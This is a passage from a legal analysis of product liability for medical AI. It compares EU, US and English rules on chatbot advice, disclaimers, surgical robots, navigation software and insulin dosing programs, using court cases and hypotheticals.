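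The origin of a large language model's error may be impossible to trace. The model learned from billions of pages, and the horseradish advice could come from a bad page or from the way the model combined good ones. The chatbot is the product, so a court would do better to ask whether it was defective than whether its answer was a product. The presumptions in Article 10 of the directive cover only defects and causation, so they would not help the man show that the answer was a product. If the court asked whether the chatbot was defective, he could rely on the presumption for technically complex cases by showing that a defect was likely.

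The argument about information is weaker still when a chatbot acts. If Doctronic's system renewed a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, she would receive pills, not advice. The company might instead argue that it provides a service. Its executives told Perrone they regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which American states regulate. In Europe that would not be enough, because software supplied as an online service is still a product. A doctor who approves a renewal provides a service, but the program behind it remains a product. The hospital avoided strict liability for the heated mattress because someone else had made it, whereas Doctronic developed its own system.

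### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer could serve as a contract term, a warning or a statement of what the product is for.

A chatbot's disclaimer has no effect as a contract term against an injured user in the EU. Under Article 15 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, she keeps her full claim even if she clicked "I agree" on terms that put all medical risks on her.

The disclaimer "this is not medical advice" has limited value as a warning because, under recital 31, a warning cannot make up for a defect. It also gives the user very little to act on, like a notice that an insulin program may choose the wrong dose. A warning should count for more if it is specific and appears when the user needs it. If the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance immediately and he goes to bed instead, the company can reasonably say that the product worked as it should.

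A statement of purpose carries more weight, because a court must consider a product's presentation and foreseeable use. But the disclaimer is only part of the presentation. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised "support that people can trust" and said that more than 260 doctors had helped. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that the marketing showed people asking how to relieve symptoms. Someone who sees that marketing and then asks the same kind of question is using the product as its maker presented it.

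Under Recital 46, a company cannot limit reasonably foreseeable use to the purpose it declares. Reasonably foreseeable use covers the use that the company states, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. A disclaimer affects only the stated use. A company that counts 230 million people asking about health each week cannot plausibly claim that such questions are unforeseeable.

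Helping somebody prepare for an appointment is different from treating her, so Futurism was a little unfair to call OpenAI's disclaimer "ludicrously self-defeating". But one conversation can easily include both. A user who asks what her potassium result means will probably ask next whether she should stop taking her tablets. If the company wants the chatbot to stay out of treatment, it can design it to refer that question to a pharmacist or doctor. If the chatbot answers confidently instead, it contradicts its own disclaimer.

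Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, which prevents it from using the state's name to win trust. The agreement also leaves injured patients free to sue.

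### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

A disclaimer can have a larger effect under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. General software is not a device even when people use it for health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. A company can therefore keep a chatbot outside the regulation by not giving it a medical purpose, even if the company knows many people will ask the chatbot medical questions.

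Under the regulation, a chatbot's intended purpose depends on its label, instructions, and promotional and sales material. If a company's terms exclude diagnosis but its advertisements show a father photographing his daughter's rash and learning what it is, a regulator could conclude that the company intended the chatbot for diagnosis.

If the chatbot is classed as a device, the company must meet the regulation's safety requirements, and an outside body will usually have to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An injured user could then cite any breach of those requirements. If the chatbot is not classed as a device, she cannot make that argument unless she persuades the court that the company should have treated it as one.

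A company might avoid medical device rules by denying that its chatbot has a medical purpose, and still be liable for medical harm it could foresee. These results are compatible because regulators and courts act at different times. Regulators must decide before sale which products to examine, and the maker's declared purpose gives them a workable rule. A court hears the case after somebody has been hurt, and can look at how people actually used the product.

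American companies face a similar boundary. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### One answer in three presentations

In 2028 a 67-year-old woman in Ghent asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It tells her she can take 400 milligrams with food, up to three times a day. That is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but she also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely. Five days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

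Suppose first that the chatbot is a general assistant, which its maker advertises for writing letters and planning holidays. The user did not mention that she was taking apixaban, and the program had no other source for that information. The company will say that its answer was right for most people and that the leaflet in the ibuprofen box warned her. She can reply that questions about common painkillers are foreseeable, that a pharmacist would have asked what else she was taking, and that one more sentence in the answer would have been enough. Her claim is reasonable but far from certain to succeed, and a court could reduce her compensation if she was careless in ignoring the leaflet.

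An expert could help her by asking the same version of the chatbot the same question a thousand times. If the warning about blood thinners is missing from 600 answers, the program has a general weakness. If it is missing from two, she faces the same difficulty as the bus driver, because a product may make some mistakes without being defective.

Now suppose the same words come from a wellness product. The company advertises answers based on each user's health information, and adds that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. At the company's invitation, the woman has connected her medical records, which list the apixaban. Her case is much stronger. She did not need to mention the drug, because the company had encouraged her to believe the program already had this information. People are entitled to expect a program with a list of a user's medicines to check it before recommending another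 medicine. She could not have learned from the disclaimer that the program does not check the list.

Finally, suppose the chatbot is a certified medical device, which the company sells for choosing non-prescription medicines and checking them against the user's prescriptions. The wrong answer is then a failure at the task for which the company sold the product. The company has some evidence in its favour, since an outside body has examined the program and may have accepted a small error rate. If the checks miss one dangerous combination in 100,000, the company might still win.

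Certification would help the company less if the woman's question fell outside the certified purpose. A device certified only for recording pain might come with a useful instruction to ask a pharmacist about medicines. But if the program then answers a question about medicines anyway, the company is in much the same position as the seller of the wellness product.

The woman suffers the same injury and reads the same words in each case, but her claim is more likely to succeed when the company promises more or the program has more information about her. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which is fine if they also design their chatbots to do less. If they change only the wording, they should gain little, because the chatbot's foreseeable use still counts.

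### American lawsuits over chatbots

An American court has considered whether a chatbot app is a product, in a case that did not concern medical advice. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

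That distinction resembles the one between software and information in recital 13, and would be just as hard to apply to a wrong medical answer. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume Garcia's account of the facts was true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, and the case produced no such finding because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

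Other courts may classify software differently. The law professor Mindy Duffourc notes that the same online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026).

In a July 2026 lawsuit, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters's argument is risky for him because a court that accepted it might treat the chatbot's advice as a professional service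 rather than a product.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The claims include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with their health care without disclosing that it can be wrong. If a European claimant could prove that similar advertising ran in her own country, that advertising would count as part of the product's presentation.

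Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they are suing under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and suicide, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users, according to a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California also sued in November, alleging that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

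The allegations in these complaints are unproven. Unlike a product liability claim, a consumer protection claim doesn't require proof that the product is defective. The states can win by proving that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety.

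## Surgical robots in American courts

A patient who brings a product liability claim after robotic surgery has to prove that the robot was defective, and the test for a defective design depends on her state. Some states let her show that the robot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others require her to show that a safer design was possible. Even if she could meet the test, she may lose because the manufacturer warned her surgeon or because federal law blocks her claim.

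### Two tests for a loader

In August 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site in California because the regular operator had not come to work. He was lifting timber to the second storey from ground that sloped in several directions. Other workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of timber hit him.

Barker's experts said the loader needed seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers, arms that steady a machine against the ground. The maker's experts replied that seat belts would stop an operator from escaping, and that outriggers were unnecessary on the kind of ground the loader was meant for. The jury sided with the maker, ten to two, after the judge told them that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use".

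The Supreme Court of California overturned the verdict. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, Tobriner (1978) objected that this wording, from section 402A, could protect a dangerous product merely because consumers expected the danger. The court had already rejected that result in a case about a lawn mower, which could be defective even though anyone could see its unguarded hole. Consumers may also have no idea how safe a product could be.

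Tobriner therefore gave claimants two alternative tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A jury applying that test can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new problems it would have caused. Consumer expectations thus became a minimum, and a product that met them could still fail the risk-utility test.

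Tobriner also shifted the burden of proof. Once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. He reasoned that the maker has most of the technical evidence. Few other states have adopted this rule.

### What everyday experience can judge

Terri Soule was driving a Chevrolet Camaro in 1984 when another car skidded into it. The Camaro's front wheel collapsed backwards and crushed the floor under her feet. She blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame for her broken ankles, while General Motors said the collision would have broken them anyway. The jury awarded her $1.65 million.

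The trial judge had told the jury that it could use the consumer-expectation test. Baxter (1994), in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, held that this was a mistake, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision at an angle. (Soule kept her award. Both sides had argued almost entirely about the technical evidence, so the mistake probably had not affected the verdict.)

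Baxter confined the test to failures that users can judge from everyday experience. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight or lose its brakes as it leaves the dealership. If a design causes such a failure, the jury can find a defect without hearing about alternative designs, and the maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence of the design's benefits. In every other case the jury has to weigh risks and benefits.

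Even a complicated machine can fail in a way that ordinary jurors can judge. Baxter discussed an earlier case in which a dockboard, a spring-loaded bridge between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker. The appeal court thought that even jurors who had never seen a dockboard could tell that no user would expect one to fly apart.

The test is harder to use for medical products. In another case Baxter discussed, a woman testified that she had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime without leaking. Her surgeon and another expert said that some failures were to be expected, and she lost. Baxter suggested that when only a specialised group uses a product, experts may sometimes testify about what that group expects. For a surgical robot, that could mean asking surgeons, even though the patient is the one injured.

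### How the European standard differs

Jurors applying Baxter's rule decide what ordinary consumers expect from their own experience and need no expert testimony on the question. The entitled-expectation standard instead requires a judge to decide how much safety people have a right to, which may take weeks of expert evidence.

Complexity therefore matters more in California than in Europe. California courts judge a claim about an obscure part of a machine under the risk-utility test instead of the consumer-expectation test. European courts apply the same standard however technical the claim is, which is why Andrews could use registry statistics to decide what patients were entitled to expect of a metal hip.

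The Californian test covers fewer cases than the English one, but it is stricter on manufacturers when it applies. English judges may consider a product's benefits when they set the expected level of safety. Under the Californian test, a manufacturer whose new car's brakes fail outside the dealership cannot use the car's comfort or low price as a defense.

### Alternative designs and the rule for medical devices

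The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement limits the consumer-expectation test more than *Soule* does. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to prove both. Consumer expectations are only one factor in comparing the designs.

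Section 6(c) has a separate rule for drugs and devices that patients can get only through a health-care provider. Their design is defective only if reasonable providers who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe them to any class of patients. So if a device is right for even a small group of patients, patients outside that group cannot win a design-defect claim under this rule.

Suppose a surgical robot seriously injures 30 patients in every 10,000 operations because its arms press too hard on tissue the surgeon cannot see. A pressure sensor would prevent 20 of those injuries, but it would also stop the robot unnecessarily, and the delays would cause 4 serious complications. The sensor would cost $100 per operation.

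- Net reduction in serious injuries: 20 − 4 = 16
- Total cost: 10,000 × $100 = $1,000,000
- Cost of each injury avoided: $1,000,000 ÷ 16 = $62,500

A jury could well find the robot defective under section 2(b). The patient would probably lose under section 6(c), even if the sensor cost only a dollar, because doctors would still use the robot without the sensor for some patients. The rule makes some sense for a drug, since chemists often cannot remove a side effect without creating a different drug, but engineers can add a sensor to a robot. Courts have been reluctant to adopt section 6(c), and the Supreme Court of Nebraska expressly rejected it in 2000.

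The states now fall into roughly three groups, although their courts word the tests differently and make many exceptions.

| Main approach to design defects | Examples |
|---|---|
| Either test can prove a defect | California, Arizona, Hawaii, Pennsylvania |
| Consumer expectations | Florida, Nevada |
| Risk-utility, usually with a safer alternative | Texas, Michigan, Georgia, South Carolina, Iowa, Ohio |

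Only some states have moved towards the Restatement. In 1994 Baxter listed Ohio among the states that accepted both tests, but its legislature has since dropped consumer expectations as a separate test. The highest courts of Florida in 2015 and Nevada in 2017 refused to replace the consumer-expectation test with section 2(b). California kept both of its tests, as confirmed by a 2017 appeal decision quoted by the legal research service Alexi.

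A state's general test may not apply to medical devices. California courts have exempted implanted prescription devices from strict liability for design defects, so patients must prove negligence, a manufacturing defect or an inadequate warning. A surgical robot is not an implant, so this exemption may not cover it. Pennsylvania law was unclear on whether strict liability applied to medical devices at all. A federal appeals court referred the question to the state's supreme court in a case about a C.R. Bard filter, according to Winston & Strawn's *Third Circuit Sends Important and Unresolved Medical Device Liability Questions*.

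### The robot that stopped

A surgeon using Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot sits at a console and directs instruments that enter the patient through small cuts. In June 2005, a surgeon in Pennsylvania had begun using one to remove Roland Mracek's prostate when the robot started to display error messages. The team restarted it several times, and a company representative came to help, but it kept failing. Kelly (2009), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, wrote that about 45 minutes passed between the team abandoning the robot and having ordinary keyhole equipment ready.

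A week later Mracek had heavy bleeding, and he was left with erectile dysfunction and pain. He sued Intuitive but did not submit an expert report, because he thought any juror could see that a robot that repeatedly shut down was defective.

Kelly disagreed and dismissed the claim before trial. He compared two earlier cases from the same federal appeals court. Jurors could decide without an expert whether a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades needed a guard, but they needed an expert to judge a truck's bumper. Kelly thought the robot was more complex than the bumper.

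Mracek also relied on the malfunction theory, which lets a claimant prove an unidentified defect from the way a product failed. He had to show that the robot malfunctioned and rule out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. Kelly held that Mracek had not ruled out other causes, which could have included the surgeon's decisions or other equipment in the room. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement contains a version of this theory. Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, described it as an exception to the usual need to identify a specific defect.

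On appeal, Barry (2010) upheld the dismissal mainly because nothing showed that the malfunction had caused Mracek's injuries. Erectile dysfunction can follow prostate surgery even when all the equipment works. The surgeon had chosen the robot to reduce that risk, but this did not prove that Mracek would have avoided the condition if the robot had kept working. His urologist had called the operation "very successful" and had not blamed the delay for his erectile dysfunction.

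Barry's reason is stronger than Kelly's, and Mracek would probably have lost in California too, because both of Tobriner's tests require proof of causation. The 2024 directive would have helped him obtain the robot's records. But its presumption for obvious malfunctions applies only if the malfunction caused the damage, so he would still have needed medical evidence.

Jurors may not always need an expert to decide whether a robot is defective. In Nevada, according to Abnormal Use's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Exclusion of Plaintiff's Expert in Medical Device Case*, an "unexpected, dangerous malfunction" is enough to show a defect, and a patient with a failed artificial joint did not have to identify the specific defect. The court that rejected Mracek's appeal has since taken a generous view of juries in a case about a pistol, where Bibas (2025) began his opinion, "Do not underestimate jurors."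 According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey, the ruling requires an expert only when the jury would otherwise have to speculate.

Under that approach, the type of failure matters more than the robot's complexity. If an arm moved without a command and tore an artery, jurors would not need an engineer to tell them that the robot was less safe than patients expect. The case is less clear if the robot displays an error message and stops. Stopping may be what a safe robot should do when it detects a fault, so an expert would have to explain whether this one stopped too readily or developed too many faults.

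### A warning for the hospital

Fred Taylor's claim against Intuitive reached a jury because it concerned the company's warnings. In September 2008 his surgeon, Scott Bildsten, used a da Vinci robot to remove his prostate at a hospital in Washington state. Bildsten had removed at least 80 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Experts said surgeons needed 150 to 250 robotic operations to become confident.

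Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39 and he had had three such operations. The company had also warned that the patient should lie with his head tilted steeply downwards, but Bildsten did not position Taylor this way because of his weight. During the operation Taylor's rectum was torn. He later needed a colostomy bag, could not walk without help, and died about four years after the operation.

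Bildsten and the hospital settled. Intuitive told the jury that it had warned the surgeon, and the jury found that it had not been negligent in doing so. Taylor's widow argued that the company should have warned the hospital too, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it.

The Supreme Court of Washington agreed and ordered a new trial. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, Owens (2017) reasoned that a hospital cannot set sensible requirements for its surgeons unless it knows the robot's risks. She added that an aircraft maker would not give the manual only to the pilots, because the airline needs a copy too.

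Owens also held that the warnings had to meet a strict liability standard. Comment k to section 402A exempts useful products that nobody can make completely safe, such as the old rabies vaccine, but only if they come with proper warnings, so a maker cannot use the exemption to excuse a bad warning. This reading of the comment is sound, but it fits less well with Washington's statute, which refers to the manufacturer's "negligence".

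Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty to warn. But the burden on the maker is small, since it only has to send the hospital information it has already written for surgeons. The better objection is that another warning might not have helped Taylor. His surgeon knew he was a poor candidate and operated anyway, and two other Washington hospitals required only three or four supervised operations instead of two. Owens allowed the jury at the new trial to consider whether the surgeon's negligence had broken the chain of causation, in which case Intuitive would owe nothing.

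### When there is no learned intermediary

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a prescription product can meet its duty to warn the patient by properly warning her doctor, who then decides what to tell her. Owens quoted three reasons for the rule from an earlier Washington case: the doctor has to learn about the product, he uses his own judgment and his knowledge of the patient, and the patient relies mainly on that judgment. Owens held that the rule did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, because surgeons do not act as intermediaries between makers and hospitals.

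These reasons become weaker as a machine takes over the doctor's decisions. A doctor who prescribes an insulin pump can judge whether a patient will manage it safely, so warnings about choosing suitable patients should still go to the doctor. But the doctor is not there when the pump loses its sensor signal at night. If the patient can protect herself by turning off automatic dosing, she needs to receive the warning about signal loss herself.

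A retinal screening program may involve no doctor until it reports disease, so a patient it clears may never speak to anyone at the clinic who could explain its error rate. The clinic resembles the hospital in *Taylor* because it chose the program and decides how to use it. Warning the clinic therefore makes sense, but it is a poor substitute for telling the patient. A consumer chatbot has no intermediary, since nobody prescribes it.

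Section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement already covers some of these cases by requiring a maker to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts developed this idea partly for mass vaccinations, in which patients often received a vaccine without an individual consultation. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court also refused to apply the ordinary rule to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to women. A company that advertises an automated pump to patients could face the same argument in New Jersey.

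If even a direct warning would give the patient nothing to act on, her better claim is that the design was unsafe.

### Two strokes after sinus surgery

Navigation software shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 the American company Acclarent announced that its TruDi system for sinus surgery would use machine learning. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

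Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted seven FDA reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. The later reports described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position.

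That is a large increase, but it does not show that the AI caused it. The reports are unconfirmed, several may concern the same incident, and the count does not account for how many operations surgeons performed with each version. If they used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation might hardly have changed.

Two patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery on 23 June 2022, according to court records cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*. She alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon, Marc Dean, who injured an artery that supplies the brain, and she had a stroke. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent ignored Dean's warnings about problems with the new technology and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it.

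Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published its report in early 2026, and no court had decided whether the system was defective.

Dean's evidence could be awkward for both sides. He may be able to explain what the screen showed him. But by 2024 he had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, and the company could blame his surgery for the injuries.

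TruDi had at least one confirmed problem. In September 2023 Acclarent began a recall because one version of the software could display the tip of a certain curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA said the error could cause spinal fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. But Reuters describes both patients' operations as balloon procedures, so the recall does not prove what happened to them.

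In a state that uses the consumer-expectation test, the patients could argue that a navigation system's basic function is to show where an instrument is, and that the system plainly fails if its screen shows the instrument safely inside the sinus when it is beside a major artery. The argument would be weaker if the display was wrong by only a millimetre or two, because surgeons know that navigation is not exact.

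Texas requires proof of a safer alternative design. One of the suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the company added AI, so the older version may serve as that design. The company would struggle to argue that the older version was impossible to build, because it had already been on the market. The patient would still have to show that the older version would probably have prevented her stroke.

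Acclarent's claim that it was only a distributor may also matter, because Texas generally protects sellers that did not make a defective product, unless they took part in designing it. Fernihough's allegation that Acclarent's president pushed for AI as a marketing tool could help her prove that the company was more than a distributor.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

A patient may lose a lawsuit before the court considers the device's design, because federal law can override, or "preempt", state liability law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

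In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and the label advised against using it in patients like Riegel. Riegel survived after emergency surgery and sued Medtronic. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, eight to one.

The FDA had reviewed the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding route, which requires evidence that a device is reasonably safe and effective. After approval, the maker needed permission to change the design in ways that affected safety. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury verdict against the approved design would amount to an additional state requirement. He also thought jurors would see the injured patient but not the patients the device had helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to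 take away injured patients' right to sue.

Most devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is easier to obtain than premarket approval and requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance does not generally block design claims, because the FDA checks equivalence more than safety. At that time, the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

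Both da Vinci and TruDi went through FDA clearance, so *Riegel* should not block claims about them. Reuters reports that most AI devices need no tests on patients, and that makers can often rely on an older device without AI to get clearance. If a patient claims that the AI made the device more dangerous, it would be odd to treat the FDA's clearance as settling that claim.

Patients harmed by similar products can therefore have very different rights. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an early automated insulin system, had premarket approval, while the Omnipod 5 had clearance. If similar programming errors caused the same overdose in a user of each system, only the Omnipod user could bring an ordinary design claim. IDx-DR reached the market through a third route, De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether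 that route blocks claims.

The MiniMed user may still have a claim if the company broke a federal requirement and state law gives her a remedy for the same failure. For example, the company might have shipped a program that differed from the approved version. But if the approved program calculated the wrong dose, her claim would probably fail. In Europe or Britain, the approval would not stop her from arguing that people were entitled to a safer program.

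### Proving a better algorithm

General Motors asked the California Supreme Court in *Soule* to abolish the consumer-expectation test. It argued that consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be, and that jurors focus on one accident even though a design has to work for everybody. The risk-utility test lets the manufacturer show how its design affects other users, and gives engineers some idea of what a jury will consider.

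Baxter answered that consumers do have legitimate expectations about basic safety, and that his limits on the test dealt with the company's main concerns. The test also has a practical advantage for patients, because someone whose robot moved on its own does not have to hire engineers to design a better one.

Proving that a better algorithm was feasible can be even harder than proving that a better machine part was. An expert who says a car needs a stronger bracket can make one and test it. To show that a safer navigation program was feasible, an expert may need thousands of scans, the original training data and enough money to train a new model. The maker will then say that the new model makes different mistakes. If patients always had to produce this evidence, many valid claims would be too expensive to bring.

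A later, corrected version of the company's robot would make the patient's case easier, but federal courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof that the earlier design was defective. They may admit them if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

The consumer-expectation test will not help plaintiffs with every error, however. A juror could not tell from experience that the boy in Cologne had received too much insulin. In cases like his, the burden of proof may matter more than the choice between the two tests. In Texas, he would have to prove that a safer algorithm was feasible. Under *Barker*, if strict liability covered his pump, he would have to prove only that the program's design caused his seizure, and the company would then have to justify the design.

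General Motors complained that this forced makers to prove that no safer design existed. Baxter replied that a maker has to show only that its design's benefits outweighed its dangers, not that the design was the safest possible. It is reasonable to ask this of a company that chose the algorithm and holds the test data.

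## Proposals to change the test for software and AI

In California, a company may have to justify the algorithm it chose. In England, a patient harmed by a downloaded dosing app probably cannot bring a strict liability claim, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only "goods or electricity". The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, is consulting on whether to change this. Other proposals include creating a new kind of defect for products that behave unpredictably and reviving an AI liability law that the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

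### Software outside the 1987 Act

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it considered who is liable when AI causes harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that strict liability typically applies only to AI inside a tangible product, and that pure software and most standalone AI services fall outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

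Suppose a company puts the same dosing program in an insulin pump and in a phone app for people who inject themselves, and the program doubles a dose in both. The pump's user can claim under the Act, but the app's user must prove that somebody was careless. If nobody was, she usually bears the loss, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains.

The distinction between software on a physical medium and software alone comes partly from the law of sales. In a 1996 case about a council's poll tax software, Sir Iain Glidewell reasoned that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program alone was not. This is a poor guide to patient safety, whatever its merits in a contract dispute, because a doubled dose is equally dangerous whether or not the device's software came on a disk.

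The Taskforce nevertheless thought that English law could largely deal with AI without a special regime, mainly through contract and negligence. It expected that developers of task-specific programs would often owe a duty of care, and that developers of general-purpose models would be less exposed to liability when somebody else put the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. A patient could therefore sue the developer of a retinal program more easily than the developer of the general model behind a chatbot.

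She would still have to prove carelessness. The Taskforce identified three features of AI that create legal uncertainty: an unpredictable link between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and users' limited control. The Taskforce may well be right that negligence law can accommodate AI, but these features make negligence harder to prove.

### What the Law Commission proposes

*Product Liability*, the Law Commission's terms of reference for its review, described the Act in December 2025 as "no longer fit for purpose". The law firm Freshfields inferred that the Commission was asking how, rather than whether, to reform the law. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law.

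The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its main provisional proposals. Many resemble the 2024 directive, but there are some differences.

| Issue | 1987 Act | Law Commission's proposals | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded software | Probably not a product | A product | A product |
| Design features of online platforms | Not mentioned | Products | Not mentioned separately from software |
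| Proof of defect | Always the claimant's task | Rebuttable presumption in exceptionally difficult cases | Several rebuttable presumptions |
| Sharing the risk of uncertainty | No provision | A risk-sharing mechanism in exceptionally difficult cases | No provision |
| Final deadline for claims | Ten years | Ten years, restarting if a producer substantially modifies the product | Ten years, restarting after a substantial modification |
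| Harm that emerges slowly | Ten years | 25 years | 25 years for personal injury |

The new definition of a product would include AI systems whether they are supplied inside a device, on a disk or as a download. The injured app user could then sue on the same basis as the pump user. Software companies would need insurance against such claims and would probably pass some of the cost on to hospitals and patients. A hobbyist who publishes a free app should remain protected, because the Commission wants to keep the existing defences, including one for people who supply products outside any business and without seeking profit.

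The proposal on online platforms goes further than the text of the directive. Suppose an app for people with eating disorders repeatedly recommends posts about extreme fasting to a girl with anorexia. Her lawyers could argue that the recommendation feature is defective without arguing that each post is a product. Software and information are harder to separate in a chatbot, which both writes and delivers its advice. Even if the law classifies AI systems as products, a court may still have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong statement about ibuprofen is a defect or only information.

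The Commission would also let injured people sue online marketplaces, fulfilment companies that store and ship goods, and UK representatives of foreign manufacturers. This would help a patient whose glucose sensor came from an overseas seller she cannot realistically sue. Marketplaces would have to check their sellers more carefully, and some cheap devices might disappear from sale.

Another proposal concerns psychiatric harm. The Act treats an impairment of a person's mental condition as personal injury, but it does not specify when someone can claim for the effects of seeing another person hurt. A new framework could settle whether a mother can claim if she develops a psychiatric illness after finding her son having a seizure that his pump caused. Allowing such claims would help families but make it harder for manufacturers to predict how many people could sue over one overdose.

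### A clearer test for defects

The Law Commission wants a "clearer and more structured framework" for deciding what counts as a defect. It has heard that people are unsure what courts should consider. The English cases support this complaint, because Burton excluded avoidability while Hickinbottom and Andrews were willing to consider it.

Copying the directive's nine circumstances would not alone solve this problem for the Commission, because the list mentions neither avoidability nor a product's benefits and does not tell courts how to weigh the circumstances against each other. A more useful framework would specify whether avoidability and benefits are relevant, what a court should compare the product with, and which date counts for a product that its maker updates every month.

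In the case of the retinal program that missed the bus driver's disease, a court using a structured test could first identify the alternatives that were established at the time of her examination. It could then ask whether the program was materially less safe than they were, and whether its benefits justified the difference. Her lawyers would know from the start that they needed evidence about specialists and rival programs, and the company would know that convenience alone could not justify a poor detection rate.

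A fixed order of questions can also cause problems. The first program of its kind has no established alternative to compare it with, and a patient whose pump empties its reservoir overnight should not need a statistical comparison to prove a defect. Hickinbottom disliked rigid rules for similar reasons. A safer framework would deal separately with obvious failures and leave the court some discretion over the rest.

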